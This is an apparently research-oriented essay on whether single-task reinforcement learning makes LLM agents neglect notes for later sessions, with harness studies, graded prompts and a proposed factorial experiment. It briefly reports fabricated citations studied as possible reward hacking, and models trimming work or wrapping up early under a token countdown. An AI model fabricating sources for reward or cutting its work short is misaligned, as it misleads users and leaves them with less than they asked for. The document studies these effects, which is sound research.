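Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, put the question to an agent that uses a search tool. Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to $T$ rounds of searching. If $c$ out of $n$ sampled attempts succeed at a given $T$, the estimate is

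$$\text{PASS@}(k,T) = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

A model that succeeds in 2 of 64 attempts has an estimated 3% chance of succeeding in a single attempt and a 24% chance of succeeding at least once in eight. If training only makes an agent more reliable, its lead over the original model should be largest at $k=1$ and shrink as the number of attempts, $k$, grows, but if training adds ability, a gap should remain however many attempts the original model gets.

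Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, once with RL and once by imitating expert solutions. The most informative test used 100 questions that need two searches, where the second depends on the result of the first, such as finding the nationality of a film's director. With one attempt per question, the original model solved 36.3% and the RL model 33.5%. With 64 attempts per question, the original model solved 77 questions, the RL model 81, and the imitation model 73. They conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do.

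The evidence for that is thin. The RL model solved five questions that the original never solved, and failed one that the original had solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which weren't part of the training, the same two models each solved three that the other missed. Failing all 64 attempts at a question doesn't prove that a model can't solve it, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64. The contrast between RL and imitation is stronger, since the RL model solved nine questions that the imitation model missed, and the imitation model solved only one that the RL model missed.

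Zhai and colleagues' explanation of their results also narrows the disagreement. They think RL made the agent favour the existing strategies that more often led to a correct answer, without adding many new ones. Both models got nearly all the benefit of searching from the first two rounds, but the RL model was better at turning what it had found into an answer. On this view, training can extend what an agent achieves only if the useful behaviour already occurs occasionally. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions for separating the two effects of fine-tuning, which may help make the dispute more precise.

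Repeated sampling can measure how often the starting checkpoint leaves a useful note. An experimenter would run the same session repeatedly and give each note to the same reader. The number of attempts has to stay modest, because with enough of them an agent with no judgment will save the right fact by luck. An agent that records one of 20 facts at random has a 96% chance of saving the one that matters at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 34% in eight.

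Repeating the same sampling on checkpoints from before and after single-task RL gives another check on whether an agent lost the ability to judge what is worth noting or the inclination to take notes. If the agent took fewer notes after training but still recorded the right fact far more often than one time in 20, that would be consistent with short-horizon bias.

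## Changing the harness and the prompt

An experimenter can also keep the weights fixed and change the software around the model, which costs far less than another training run. The experimenter should first check whether the harness preserved what the agent tried to save.

### Harness faults that look like short-sightedness

*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used RL to train a large model on command-line tasks that could take more than 300 turns. In one training campaign, the harness requested summaries too long for the context budget, and 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed. The harness then kept only a short fragment of the history. Agents redid finished work, the average attempt grew from 22 turns to 30, and more attempts ran out of time.

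In the logs, these agents would look as if they had neglected to keep any record. The run didn't crash and kept producing attempts and rewards. An engineer who saw only the growing number of turns might have added a length penalty, but Yang and colleagues point out that this would not have fixed the memory failure. An agent that has lost a test result can save turns only by not rerunning the test, so the penalty would have trained it to proceed without the result.

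A reward that counted later work would hardly have helped either. About 983 of 1,000 attempts at a full summary would have failed however well the agent chose what to keep, so training would have had little to reinforce. The requested length or the budget had to change. Recognising such a fault requires checking what information the agent still has after each compaction and whether it repeats steps whose results have disappeared.

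The training software also started more attempts than it needed and cancelled the slowest to avoid waiting for them. In one measured step, it cancelled 48 of 561. Cancelled attempts contribute nothing to the update, so the model gets less practice on the longest tasks, where notes are likely to be most useful. Cancelling doesn't penalise slow work, and it would reduce this practice under any reward.

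A harness can also make an agent hurry. Compaction alone, which shortens the agent's history, wasn't enough to stop Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up early, so Anthropic used context resets, which give the agent a clean start. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes a rarer form of this behaviour in a newer model. In very long sessions, the model occasionally suggests a new session or trims its own work, most often when the harness displays a countdown of remaining tokens. The guide recommends hiding the countdown or, if the harness has to show it, adding a sentence of reassurance. The tendency to react to a countdown must come from training, but a developer can remove the trigger without retraining the model.

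### The same model in different harnesses

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, measured the effect of the harness by running five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In the simplest harness, ReAct, the model alternates between thinking and acting. In the second, the model writes a plan and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. The third has separate roles for planning, acting and reviewing progress.

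On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three roles. These figures leave out attempts affected by a software bug at the model's provider. Counting those attempts as failures shrinks the gap between the best and worst harness from 28 points to 14. GPT-5.5's gap was 6 points. With the affected attempts removed, Opus 4.7 had the largest gap of any model, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness.

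The harness also changed how many tool calls the agents made. On the harder questions, the average across models was 22.0 calls per attempt with ReAct and 6.4 with the plan-first harness. Someone who saw only the plan-first logs might conclude that training had taught these models to rush.

Some of the difference in accuracy comes from factors other than how the harness organises the work. The two planning harnesses had a web search tool and a text editor, whereas ReAct had a browser and no editor. For Opus 4.7, both had almost the same estimated advantage over ReAct, so the tools they shared may explain much of it. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which may have made a separate planning step more valuable than usual. Each GAIA question stands alone, so the study shows how much a harness can change a score, but not whether it affects preparation for later sessions.

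Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, tested a memory system more directly. Their harness, Recuris, keeps a record of which goals the agent has completed and a library of skills learned from earlier failures. To find out how much the machinery itself contributed, they ran four models on simulated customer-service tasks in three ways: without Recuris, with Recuris but no learned content, and with the learned content. The changes in success, in percentage points, were:

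| Model | Adding the empty system | Then adding learned content |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | +5.2 | +10.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.3 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | +0.9 | 0.0 |

None of the empty system's effects is distinguishable from zero. Each interval extends about 5 or 6 points either side of the estimate, so a moderate effect on any one model is still possible. The average of the four effects is a gain of 1.3 points, with an interval from about −1.5 to +4.1 if we treat them as independent.

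The learned content had a clear effect only on GPT-OSS-20B. For the other three models, the full system was no more useful than the empty one, so their results can't show whether machinery or content matters more. Every study of agent memory should still include the empty system as a control. If an agent does better after being given a notes folder with notes in it, this control shows how much of the gain came from the folder and the prompt that describes it.

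On the same benchmark, the agent alone solved 58.1% of tasks. It solved 65.6% when its prompt contained the whole skill library and it had to choose what to use. With the record of completed goals and no skills, it solved 82.0%. Recuris, which supplies a skill just as the agent is about to make a change, reached 83.6%. The 1.6-point difference between the last two is well within the variation that Yu and colleagues found when they reran an identical system, so good timing may have contributed very little. Recuris's lead over the agent with the full library is therefore weak evidence that agents are poor at consulting their own memory.

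### Why a successful repair doesn't identify the cause

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, left the working agent unchanged and ran a second model beside it. This model keeps a store of requirements, facts and failed attempts, and at intervals it decides whether to add a reminder to the working agent's context. With Opus 4.6 writing the reminders, Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. When Opus 4.6 was also the working agent, its score rose by 2.4 points.

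The second model was stronger than Sonnet 4.5 and did part of the agent's job, so Sonnet's gain doesn't show that its harness had been the problem. The reminders could have made up for poor judgment, for a trained habit of ignoring earlier discoveries, or for a bad harness. Opus 4.6 gained less, which fits the view that some of Sonnet's gain came from the second model's skill, although Opus may also have needed less help.

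For the missing note about the date bug, it matters whether the new harness lets the agent write notes or writes them for it. If the agent starts leaving useful notes once it has a folder that later sessions will read, the lack of an opportunity was at least part of the cause. If a second model has to write the notes, the improvement is compatible with all three explanations.

Replacing one part at a time can also mislead, because the value of a part depends on the others. In *AgentSpec*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini run a simulated delivery business and swapped parts of its harness. A more structured memory raised hourly profit from 8.5 to 30.7 when the model alternated between thinking and acting. With simple step-by-step reasoning, the gains from more structured memory were weaker and less consistent. An experimenter who tested memory only with step-by-step reasoning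 would have underestimated how much it can help.

### When training and harness interact

The harness used in training can affect what the model learns, so comparing the same checkpoints in another harness may give different results. *AgentSpec* concludes that models trained with RL work best when they are trained in the kind of harness they will later use.

*Playing with Fire* studied this problem with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. It used three harnesses that differed in how much information they gave the model and how much they left it to work out. RL in the more informative harnesses greatly improved a 4-billion-parameter model, but the improvement didn't carry over to an unseen harness that required basic knowledge of the game. Further RL in one harness could even make the model worse in another it had already trained in. For a 120-billion-parameter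 model that already played better, the gains did carry over to unseen harnesses.

The paper attributes the difference to the models' ability before RL. That is plausible, but the models also differ greatly in size. The result also means that a change in note-writing seen in one harness may be specific to that harness. Suppose single-task RL in harness A lowers the share of sessions with a useful note from 20% to 5% in A, but leaves it at 20% in harness B. Then the model has learned to skip notes under A's conditions. If the share falls to 5% in both, the training has changed something more general.

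A skill that doesn't carry over to a new harness can still speed up later learning. The researchers trained the small model to reconstruct what players could infer about hidden cards. That skill didn't transfer directly between harnesses, but in later training the model needed about half as many steps to reach the original model's reward level. A checkpoint that leaves no notes in an unfamiliar harness may therefore be closer to learning to leave them than its behaviour suggests.

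A similar dependence can arise without RL, as in the two copies of Qwen3-8B trained on recordings with persistent or disappearing Python variables. The scores given earlier came from tests with a generous limit of 80 tool calls per block of code. May and colleagues also tried a limit of 25:

| Variables in training | Variables in the test | Limit of 80 | Limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persist | Persist | 0.77 | 0.66 |
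| Persist | Disappear | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Disappear | Persist | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Disappear | Disappear | 0.51 | 0.26 |

Each packing puzzle had 40 to 65 items to inspect. With the generous limit, the copy trained on persistent variables could inspect them all in a single block, so it mostly just repeated work when it lost its variables, using 4.4 times the usual number of tokens. The lower limit interrupted the inspection partway through, the variables disappeared, and the agent started again from the top of the list. It made an average of 681 inspections per episode but saw only about 26 different items.

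The agent repeated finished work, as the agents in *T1* did, but for a different reason. In *T1*, the harness failed to deliver a summary. May and colleagues' harness worked as intended, and the agent was told that variables would disappear, but it had learned to rely on them. With the generous limit, it still tried to use missing variables in 3.8 turns per episode.

In a further experiment, May and colleagues tested whether the agent could recover. They preserved its variables through interruptions without telling it, which stopped the errors about missing variables but recovered only 17% of the lost quality (interval 1% to 36%). When they then told the agent which variables they had preserved, the share of interruptions after which it started over fell from 86% to 31%, but the quality of its final answers didn't change.

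The agent now had the data and knew it, but still couldn't use them well. The test was imperfect because the rest of the prompt still stated that variables would disappear. But it does show that correcting an agent's beliefs about its situation can change what it does next without improving the result. An experiment on notes should therefore measure the success of later sessions as well as the number of notes.

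### What developers ask long-running agents to do

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends that, for work spanning several context windows, developers use the first window to write tests and setup scripts, and have the model keep test results in a structured file and progress in free-form notes. In each new window, the model should first read those files and the project's commit history. One suggested prompt tells the model that the harness will compact the context and that it can keep working, then instructs it to "save your current progress and state to memory before the context window refreshes".

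That advice is sensible for a developer, but it combines the information that work will continue with an instruction to save. If the notes improve, the developer won't know which of the two was responsible. The advice also mostly concerns continuing one long project, whereas the next agent in the date-bug example may have an unrelated bug to fix.

The same page contains prompts that discourage preparation. One instructs the model to delete temporary scripts and helper files when it finishes. Another states that "the right amount of complexity is the minimum needed for the current task". *Prompting Claude Fable 5* also advises against designing for hypothetical future requirements, but it recommends a folder for lessons from earlier runs. If an agent has received only instructions that discourage preparation, it is doing what the developer asked when it deletes a reusable script.

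Anthropic introduced some of these prompts because its models did too much. According to the guidance, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 tend to create extra files and add flexibility that nobody requested. One would expect the opposite from a strong short-horizon bias, although needless flexibility isn't the same as a useful note. Because a system prompt may discourage extra work, an experimenter must read all of it before interpreting a missing note.

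Prompts also change over time. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. If those evaluations score each task separately, as most coding benchmarks do, they wouldn't detect whether the agent wrote fewer of the notes that help only in later sessions.

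### A graded series of prompts

To separate the things that a prompt can supply, an experimenter could add them one at a time. The agent gets the same bug, tools and notes folder each time, and each prompt includes everything in the previous one:

| What the prompt adds | Example | What it suggests if useful notes first appear here |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about later sessions | "Fix the date bug. You can use the notes folder." | The agent prepares without prompting |
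| Later sessions exist | "Other agents will work on this code next week. They start with an empty conversation and can read the folder." | It had assumed that nobody would follow, or hadn't considered it |
| What they will need | "They will fix other date bugs and will have to run the tests." | It couldn't work out what would be useful |
| An instruction to save it | "Before you finish, write down what they will need." | It could write the note but didn't do so without being asked |
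| A stated reward | "Your score will include how well their sessions go." | It responds to stated incentives more than to a plain request |

If no prompt produces useful notes, then probably either the agent can't write them or the harness prevents it from doing so. Supplying a good note to the next session, as in the oracle conditions, would help distinguish these cases.

One model's results are hard to interpret, because any prompt that mentions notes might make them more common. It is more informative to give the whole series to checkpoints from before and after single-task RL. The following invented figures show the percentage of sessions with a useful note before training and in three possible cases afterwards:

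| Prompt | Before RL | Expects no later session | Gives later sessions less weight | Has lost skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Later sessions exist | 60 | 60 | 25 | 20 |
| What they will need | 70 | 70 | 35 | 40 |
| Instruction | 95 | 95 | 95 | 50 |
| Stated reward | 95 | 95 | 95 | 50 |

All three cases look the same with the first prompt. If training changed only what the agent expects, the difference from the earlier checkpoint disappears as soon as the prompt mentions later sessions. If training changed how much weight the agent gives later sessions, the difference lasts until the prompt includes the instruction. If training damaged the agent's skill, the difference remains even with the instruction. With 200 sessions per cell, a rate of 35% has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the experiment could easily distinguish 35% from 70% but not from 40%.

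Real results will be less clear, because the size of each step depends on the order in which the prompts add information. Telling an agent what later sessions need also won't help if it already has that information. The third column could have another explanation too. RL that rewards agents for staying within the request might teach them to avoid unrequested files, even if they give weight to later sessions. Measuring how often agents take unrequested actions that help only the current task, such as an extra test of the fix, would help check this. If these actions also become rarer, the agents may have become more literal rather than more short-sighted.

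### An agent that expects no later session

In single-task RL, no task is followed by another. An agent may learn to expect no later sessions and keep that belief after training. It might then leave no note even if it cares a great deal about later sessions. This belief is a fourth explanation for the missing note, and its effects can look just like short-horizon bias.

A simple model shows why. Let $c$ be the cost of the note in the current session, $B$ its total benefit to later ones, $p$ the probability the agent gives to those sessions taking place and reading the note, and $\lambda$ the weight it gives to their success relative to its own. The agent writes the note if

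$$\lambda\, p\, B > c.$$

In the running example, $c = 0.02$ and $B = 0.50$, so the agent writes if $\lambda p$ is above 0.04. An agent that gives later sessions full weight but thinks they are 3% likely ($\lambda = 1$, $p = 0.03$) won't write. Neither will an agent that is certain they will happen but gives them 3% weight ($\lambda = 0.03$, $p = 1$). If a prompt convinces both agents that later sessions will happen, only the first starts writing.

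The experimenter can then estimate $\lambda$ by changing the number of later sessions. Suppose the agent accepts that there will be $N$ of them and that the note raises success by 10 points in each. It should write if $N$ is greater than $0.2/\lambda$. An agent with full weight writes for a single later session, one with a weight of 0.1 needs three, and one with a weight of 0.03 needs seven. (A model may not calculate anything of this kind. If it follows a fixed routine, its behaviour won't change with $N$ at all, which would also be informative.)

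The difference matters for training. If the problem is the agent's expectation, developers could tell it about later sessions or include them in training, even without rewarding what happens in them. Froger and colleagues' run without downstream credit had that structure, with several tasks in a row and a reward for each task's own outcome. If the problem is the weight, merely experiencing later sessions shouldn't be enough.

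Anthropic's experience with context limits makes the fourth explanation more plausible. In the cases described above, agents wrapped up early because of what they expected to happen to their context. The main remedies were changes to the harness, but Anthropic also reports that a sentence of reassurance helps Fable 5. These are practical observations without published rates, and an expectation about running out of space is different from one about next week's work. A statement in the prompt may also fail to displace a trained routine, since May and colleagues' agent still tried to use its variables after being told they would disappear.

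An agent might also doubt the statement. A repository that looks as if several agents have worked on it would be better evidence, with dated notes from earlier sessions, a commit history and a list of bugs to fix next week. If the agent writes more notes in this repository than it does with the statement alone, disbelief may have been part of the problem. But the agent might also write more because it has old notes to imitate. To control for that, another version of the repository could contain the same notes but state that the project ends today.

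A similar control works for the prompts. Researchers can tell one group of agents that later sessions will be able to read the folder, and tell another that the harness will delete the folder before later sessions begin. Agents that consider whether later sessions can use their notes should write far fewer in the second group. If both groups write notes equally often, the words "later sessions" are probably cueing the notes.

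### What obedience leaves open

When the prompt asks for a note, writing it becomes part of the current task. An agent that gives later sessions no weight at all may still comply, because its training rewarded it for following instructions. In the simple model, an instruction adds a benefit $k$ for compliance, so the agent writes if

$$\lambda\, p\, B + k > c.$$

If $k$ is larger than $c$, the agent writes the note regardless of $\lambda$ and $p$. A good note written on request is therefore strong evidence that the agent can write one, but almost no evidence about whether it would have done so unasked. The stated reward has the same limitation, since it may give the agent a new reason to help later sessions.

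Even the milder prompts may work partly as requests. A person who hears that a colleague will take over on Monday may infer that they should leave a note, and a model trained on human conversation may do the same. Anthropic's guidance is to give models the reason for a task because this helps them infer what matters. This kind of inference complicates the experiment, because mentioning later sessions could raise both $p$ and $k$.

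Varying the note's value while keeping the prompt's wording the same would help separate obedience to an implied request from concern for later sessions. In half the sessions, the test suite would need a local database that the next agent couldn't easily discover. In the other half, the repository's main documentation would already explain how to start it. An agent merely obeying an implied request should write the note about as often in both halves, while one that considers what later sessions will gain should write it mostly in the first. A tight step limit would make the choice more revealing, because each step used on the note would leave one fewer for checking the fix.

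## One experiment that would separate all three causes

No published experiment varies the reward, the memory, the prompt and the harness together. Froger and colleagues came closest by comparing Seq-RL with and without downstream credit, but their tasks gave the agent little to prepare for. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are invented unless a sentence names the study they come from.

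### Moving the end of the session

An agent has three jobs in the repository with the date bug. In job A, it fixes the date on a web page and learns that the tests need a local database. In job B, it changes the help pages, which needs no tests. In job C, it fixes the same bug in the email reminders and has to run the tests again. The harness clears the conversation after every job but keeps a notes folder. The agent succeeds at job C 50% of the time without a note about the database and 80% with one.

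In the same-session version, the three jobs form one task, and the session ends after job C. In the later-session version, the session ends after job B, and job C is the next task. The jobs have the same order and step limits in both versions, so the note takes the same effort to write, is equally useful, and is needed after the same delay. Both prompts list all three jobs at the start, so the agent can foresee what job C will require equally easily in either version.

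Single-task reward covers job C in the same-session version but not in the later-session version. Poor judgment about what to save should make useful notes rarer in both versions, because both require the agent to recognise the same fact and write the same note. Short-horizon bias should make them rarer only in the later-session version.

The timing of the payoff is therefore the most important factor in the design. If an experimenter measured only later-session notes and found fewer after training, the agent might have learned to disregard later sessions, but it might also have lost skill or started doing less of everything. Lost skill and a general drop in effort would also reduce same-session notes, so comparing the two versions removes much of their effect.

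The comparison is fair only if the note is worth the same in both versions. The experimenter can check this with an oracle condition, by running job C with and without an expert's note in each version. If the expert's note added 30 points in one version and 15 in the other, even an unbiased agent would have reason to save more often in the first version.

### The checkpoints and the other conditions

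The experiment compares the starting checkpoint with two checkpoints trained from it, one with single-task RL and one with full downstream credit. Both RL runs use the same sequences of tasks, the same notes folder and the same number of attempts. In the single-task run, the reward for each session depends only on that session's outcome. In the full-credit run, the reward also includes the undiscounted sum of the outcomes of later sessions. The conversation is cleared partway through some training sessions, so both runs reward notes that help within a session.

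The two runs should also use equal computing time, unlike the single-task and sequential runs that Froger and colleagues compared. Even then, the model may learn much less in one run than in the other. In their experiment, average reward rose over training by only 3% when each task stood alone, and by 91% when the same tasks followed a long history. An RL run that hardly changes the model gives little evidence of what its reward would eventually teach, so the experimenter should report how much each run improved on its own reward.

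At test time, the remaining factors are:

- Memory: the agent's own notes, an expert's notes, or none.
- Prompt: a description of the jobs, or the same description with an instruction to save what job C will need.
- Harness: one that loads the notes folder at the start of each job, or one that never shows it to the agent again.
- Payoff: same session or later session.

With three checkpoints, this gives $3 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 72$ combinations, or cells. At 200 sequences per cell, the test takes 14,400 runs. Two thirds of those can start at job C because they don't use the agent's own notes.

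The two main measurements are how often the agent saves the fact about the database and how often it succeeds at job C. A text search can find most mentions of the database. If a model has to judge the notes, the experimenter should shuffle them first, because its grading may drift during the run. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) used a model with web access to check citations, and the share it called fabricated rose from 37% early in the run to 49% later, although the mix of material had hardly changed. If the experimenter graded the starting checkpoint's notes first and the trained checkpoints' notes last, a similar drift would look like an effect of training.

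### The difference of differences

Suppose the starting checkpoint saves the fact in 60% of same-session cases and 50% of later-session cases. After single-task RL, the figures are 75% and 40%. Let $S$ be the same-session rate and $L$ the later-session rate, with 0 for the starting checkpoint and 1 for the trained one. The estimate is

$$D = (S_1 - L_1) - (S_0 - L_0) = (75 - 40) - (60 - 50) = 25 \text{ points}.$$

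The starting checkpoint already favours the same-session payoff by 10 points, for whatever reason. Subtracting that gap leaves the change that came with training.

With $n$ independent sequences in each of the four cells, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}(D) = \sqrt{\frac{S_0(1-S_0) + L_0(1-L_0) + S_1(1-S_1) + L_1(1-L_1)}{n}}.$$

With the rates written as fractions, the numerator is $0.24 + 0.25 + 0.1875 + 0.24 = 0.9175$. For $n = 200$, the standard error is 6.8 points and the 95% margin is about 13, so the interval runs from 12 to 38 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, the experiment would need

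$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.9175}{0.10^2} \approx 720$$

sequences per cell, or about 2,900 across the four cells. Detecting a 10-point drop in later-session notes alone would take only about 380 per cell, since it involves two rates instead of four.

A smaller sample can easily miss an effect. Naboulsi registered a prediction that, during post-training, fabrication would rise most on questions about obscure sources. With 12 checkpoints, the test had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, and it found none. Adding three more checkpoints raised that chance to 83%, and the test again found no effect, which is better evidence against the prediction. Registering the main comparison in advance also matters here, because an experimenter with 72 cells will find some striking difference by luck.

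Of the 25 points, 15 come from the rise in same-session notes and only 10 from the fall in later-session notes. If later-session notes had stayed at 50%, $D$ would still be 15 points, even though training would have taken nothing away. The model would have learned a skill and failed to apply it across the session boundary. With 200 sequences per cell, the 10-point fall has a margin of error of just under 10 points, so the evidence that single-task RL did harm would be much weaker than the 25 points suggest.

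The checkpoint trained with full downstream credit tests whether the gap depends on how far ahead the reward counts outcomes. Suppose it saves the fact in 75% of same-session cases and 70% of later-session cases. Its gap is then 5 points, compared with 35 after single-task RL. Both runs used the same amount of RL on the same tasks, so RL in general can't explain the 30-point difference.

### Patterns that would identify each cause

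The table gives invented rates of useful notes in the same-session and later-session versions, with the prompt that only describes the jobs:

| Case | Starting checkpoint | Single-task RL | Full downstream credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon bias | 60 / 50 | 75 / 40 | 75 / 70 |
| Capability limit | 25 / 20 | 25 / 20 | 25 / 20 |
| Harness effect, folder never shown again | 10 / 5 | 10 / 5 | 10 / 5 |
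| Harness effect, folder loaded for each job | 60 / 50 | 60 / 50 | 60 / 50 |

$D$ is zero for both the capability limit and the harness effect, so it doesn't distinguish them. It would also be zero if single-task RL damaged the agent's judgment equally in both versions, lowering its rate from 60% to 45% in one and from 50% to 35% in the other. Identifying these cases requires the other factors.

If the cause is a limited ability to write notes, the instruction to save helps little, perhaps raising the later-session rate from 20% to 30%. An expert's note raises success at job C to 80%, because the agent can use a good note even though it can't write one. If the cause is short-horizon bias, the instruction raises the rate to around 95%, and the expert's note helps just as much.

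If the harness is the only cause, changing it shifts every checkpoint's success rate by the same amount. With an expert's note in the folder, success at job C stays at 50% if the harness never shows the agent the folder again, and rises to 80% if the harness loads the folder.

An experimenter shouldn't average $D$ over the two prompts. If the instruction makes every checkpoint save the fact 95% of the time, $D$ is 25 points without the instruction and zero with it, and the average of 12.5 describes neither condition. The difference between the two prompts' $D$ estimates has a wider margin of error than either estimate alone, about 19 points at 200 sequences per cell.

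### Causes that multiply

Real neglect may have all three causes, in which case the question of how much each one explains may have no answer. Suppose the agent writes a note in 40% of sessions, half of its notes contain the right fact, and the harness delivers half of those notes to the next session. The next session then gets a useful note in $0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 10\%$ of cases.

Now suppose better training would raise the first figure to 80%, a more capable model would put the right fact in every note, and a better harness would deliver every note. Each improvement doubles the result, so all three together raise it from 10% to 80%. Better training adds 10 points (14% of the total gain) if it comes first and 40 points (57%) if it comes last. Averaging over every possible order would assign a third of the gain to each cause, but that division is just a convention.

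Results for each combination are more useful than percentage shares because a developer needs to know what a change would add with their particular model and harness. The factorial design measures that directly.

### Choosing the starting checkpoint

Comparing a purely pretrained model with its final release, as many papers do, would be a mistake in this experiment. A pretrained model that can't use the tools might save nothing in either version. If it then learned to save 40% of the time in one version and 30% in the other, $D$ would be 10 points simply because the model had started at zero.

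Naboulsi's results contain an example of this problem. When the prompt asked for citations, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated one rose from 34% to 74% in post-trained checkpoints and fell from 9% to under 1% in pretrained ones, so the two changes differed by 48 points. But across all prompts, the pretrained OLMo 2 model gave a citation in only 5% of its answers, while its final release did so in 76%. Naboulsi acknowledges that the pretrained models' low fabrication rate partly reflects their failure to follow the request. A fourth pretrained model, added later, fabricated more when asked for citations, much like the post-trained ones.

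The starting checkpoint should also be the one saved immediately before the RL run. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared checkpoints from seven model families in games where cooperation benefits the group. Copies of a checkpoint played each other for 200 rounds and could see either the last two rounds or the last 40. Seeing the longer history lowered cooperation by 1.2 points in pretrained models, 8.1 points after supervised fine-tuning, and 10.9 points after later preference training or RL.

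The difference of differences was 6.9 points between the pretrained and fine-tuned checkpoints, and 2.8 points between the fine-tuned and final checkpoints, with an interval that included zero. Anyone who had compared only the first and last checkpoints might have credited preference training or RL with a change that was mostly present after fine-tuning.

Several open model families have suitable checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (2025) came with checkpoints and data from every stage of training, and includes a 7-billion-parameter model trained with RL directly from the pretrained one. *Represented but misread* (2026) used this family along with OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, which also have a checkpoint for each post-training stage. RL comes after preference training in OLMo 2 but before it in Apertus 1.5, so a pattern that appears in both is less likely to depend on the order. *Instella-MoE Technical Report*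 (2026) describes a similar release with a checkpoint from the stage that extended the context window.

Open training data would let the experimenter check whether earlier stages had already rewarded one task at a time, as was probably the case for Muse Glimmer. But the released checkpoints can't replace the two new RL runs, because successive stages differ in much more than how far the reward reaches. Naboulsi similarly judged that reward hacking could explain fake citations, but that proving it would require changing the reward during training.

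Before any RL, the starting checkpoint should be able to save the fact when instructed to and succeed at job C when given an expert's note. If it can do both but rarely saves anything unprompted, a little supervised fine-tuning could make unprompted saving common enough that RL could either raise or lower the rate. Clay and colleagues used this method to make their film quotation more common before RL. Only 20% of their training examples used the target quotation. The rest used other quotations, to keep the model from forgetting everything else.

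### Shorter work and uneven starting rates

RL can also make an agent's work shorter overall. On SWE-Bench Pro, single-task RL cut Muse Glimmer's output in fresh sessions from 19,600 to 14,800 tokens per issue and its turns from 94 to 71. An agent that works faster may leave fewer notes of any kind. Job B helps with this because the agent still has work to do after job A in both versions, and a habit of stopping early affects both. The agent could still write its note at the end of job B, which is the end of the session in only one version. The experimenter should therefore record when it writes the note.

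A control action would also help. Naboulsi checked whether requests for citations simply made answers longer by asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations. Post-trained models fabricated in 45% of those answers, compared with 74% when the prompt asked for citations. In this experiment, the control could be an optional extra test of the fix in job A, as with the graded prompts.

The agent's assignment ends when the session does. An agent that has learned to stay within its task, or that doubts job C will ever come, would therefore save less in the later-session version even if it cared about later sessions. Signs of later work in the repository could reduce the doubt. The learned tendency to stay within the task is harder to separate from short-horizon bias, and telling agents explicitly that they may leave notes for other tasks would help only partly.

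Liu and colleagues' results are a reason to use several kinds of job, since the result from one kind could be unrepresentative. They gave models the same record of past rounds and told them either that the current round was the last or that another would almost certainly follow. In a game about sharing a limited resource, being told to expect another round raised restraint by 6 points in pretrained models and 25 points in the most heavily trained ones. In a game about paying into a common fund, it made almost no difference to pretrained models and lowered contributions by 4 points in the most heavily trained ones.

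The two versions should also start at similar rates. Otherwise, $D$ can differ from zero even when training reduces the odds of saving the fact by the same factor in both. Suppose an agent saves the fact in 90% of same-session cases and 60% of later-session cases, which are odds of 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. If training divides both odds by three, the rates fall to 75% and 33%. The gap grows from 30 to 42 points, so $D$ is 12 points.

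The main example doesn't have this problem, since its 25 points correspond to a threefold change in the odds ratio. But odds ratios can change sharply when the odds are near zero. When Naboulsi added three checkpoints to the original 12, the main effect fell only from 48 to 42 points, while the odds ratio fell from 102 to 7.

### Sequences that share a repository

The calculation of 720 sequences assumes the sequences are independent. If a sequence contains five chances to save something, their results will tend to be similar because they share an agent, a history and a codebase. With a correlation of 0.2 among them, 1,000 such chances provide about as much information as 560 independent ones. The correlation can be much higher in practice. In one example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, questions about the same passage made the true standard error three times as large as the estimate that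 assumed independence. Reducing it to that estimate would take about nine times as much data.

Froger and colleagues dealt with this by resampling whole sequences when they computed their intervals for persistent sessions. But they had only 20 sequences for GAIA2 and 11 for SWE-Bench Pro, so a few unusual ones could have a large influence. If the conclusion is meant to apply to new repositories, the proposed experiment should draw its sequences from many repositories and treat each repository as the unit of analysis.

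Giving every checkpoint the same sequences allows a paired comparison. If pairing removed a third of the variance, the experiment would need 480 sequences instead of 720. Repeated attempts at each sequence also reduce the variance. In another worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, going from one attempt per question to ten reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points with the same 198 questions.

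### How many times to repeat the training

Testing one trained checkpoint on thousands of sequences shows very precisely how that checkpoint behaves, but it doesn't show what single-task RL usually does. Drawing a conclusion about training requires repeating the training run.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found this out late in their project. They had spent weeks comparing ways of fine-tuning models to reason in Greek. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial adapter weights and the order of the data. Accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This range was larger than every effect they had been interpreting, so they had to give up five conclusions.

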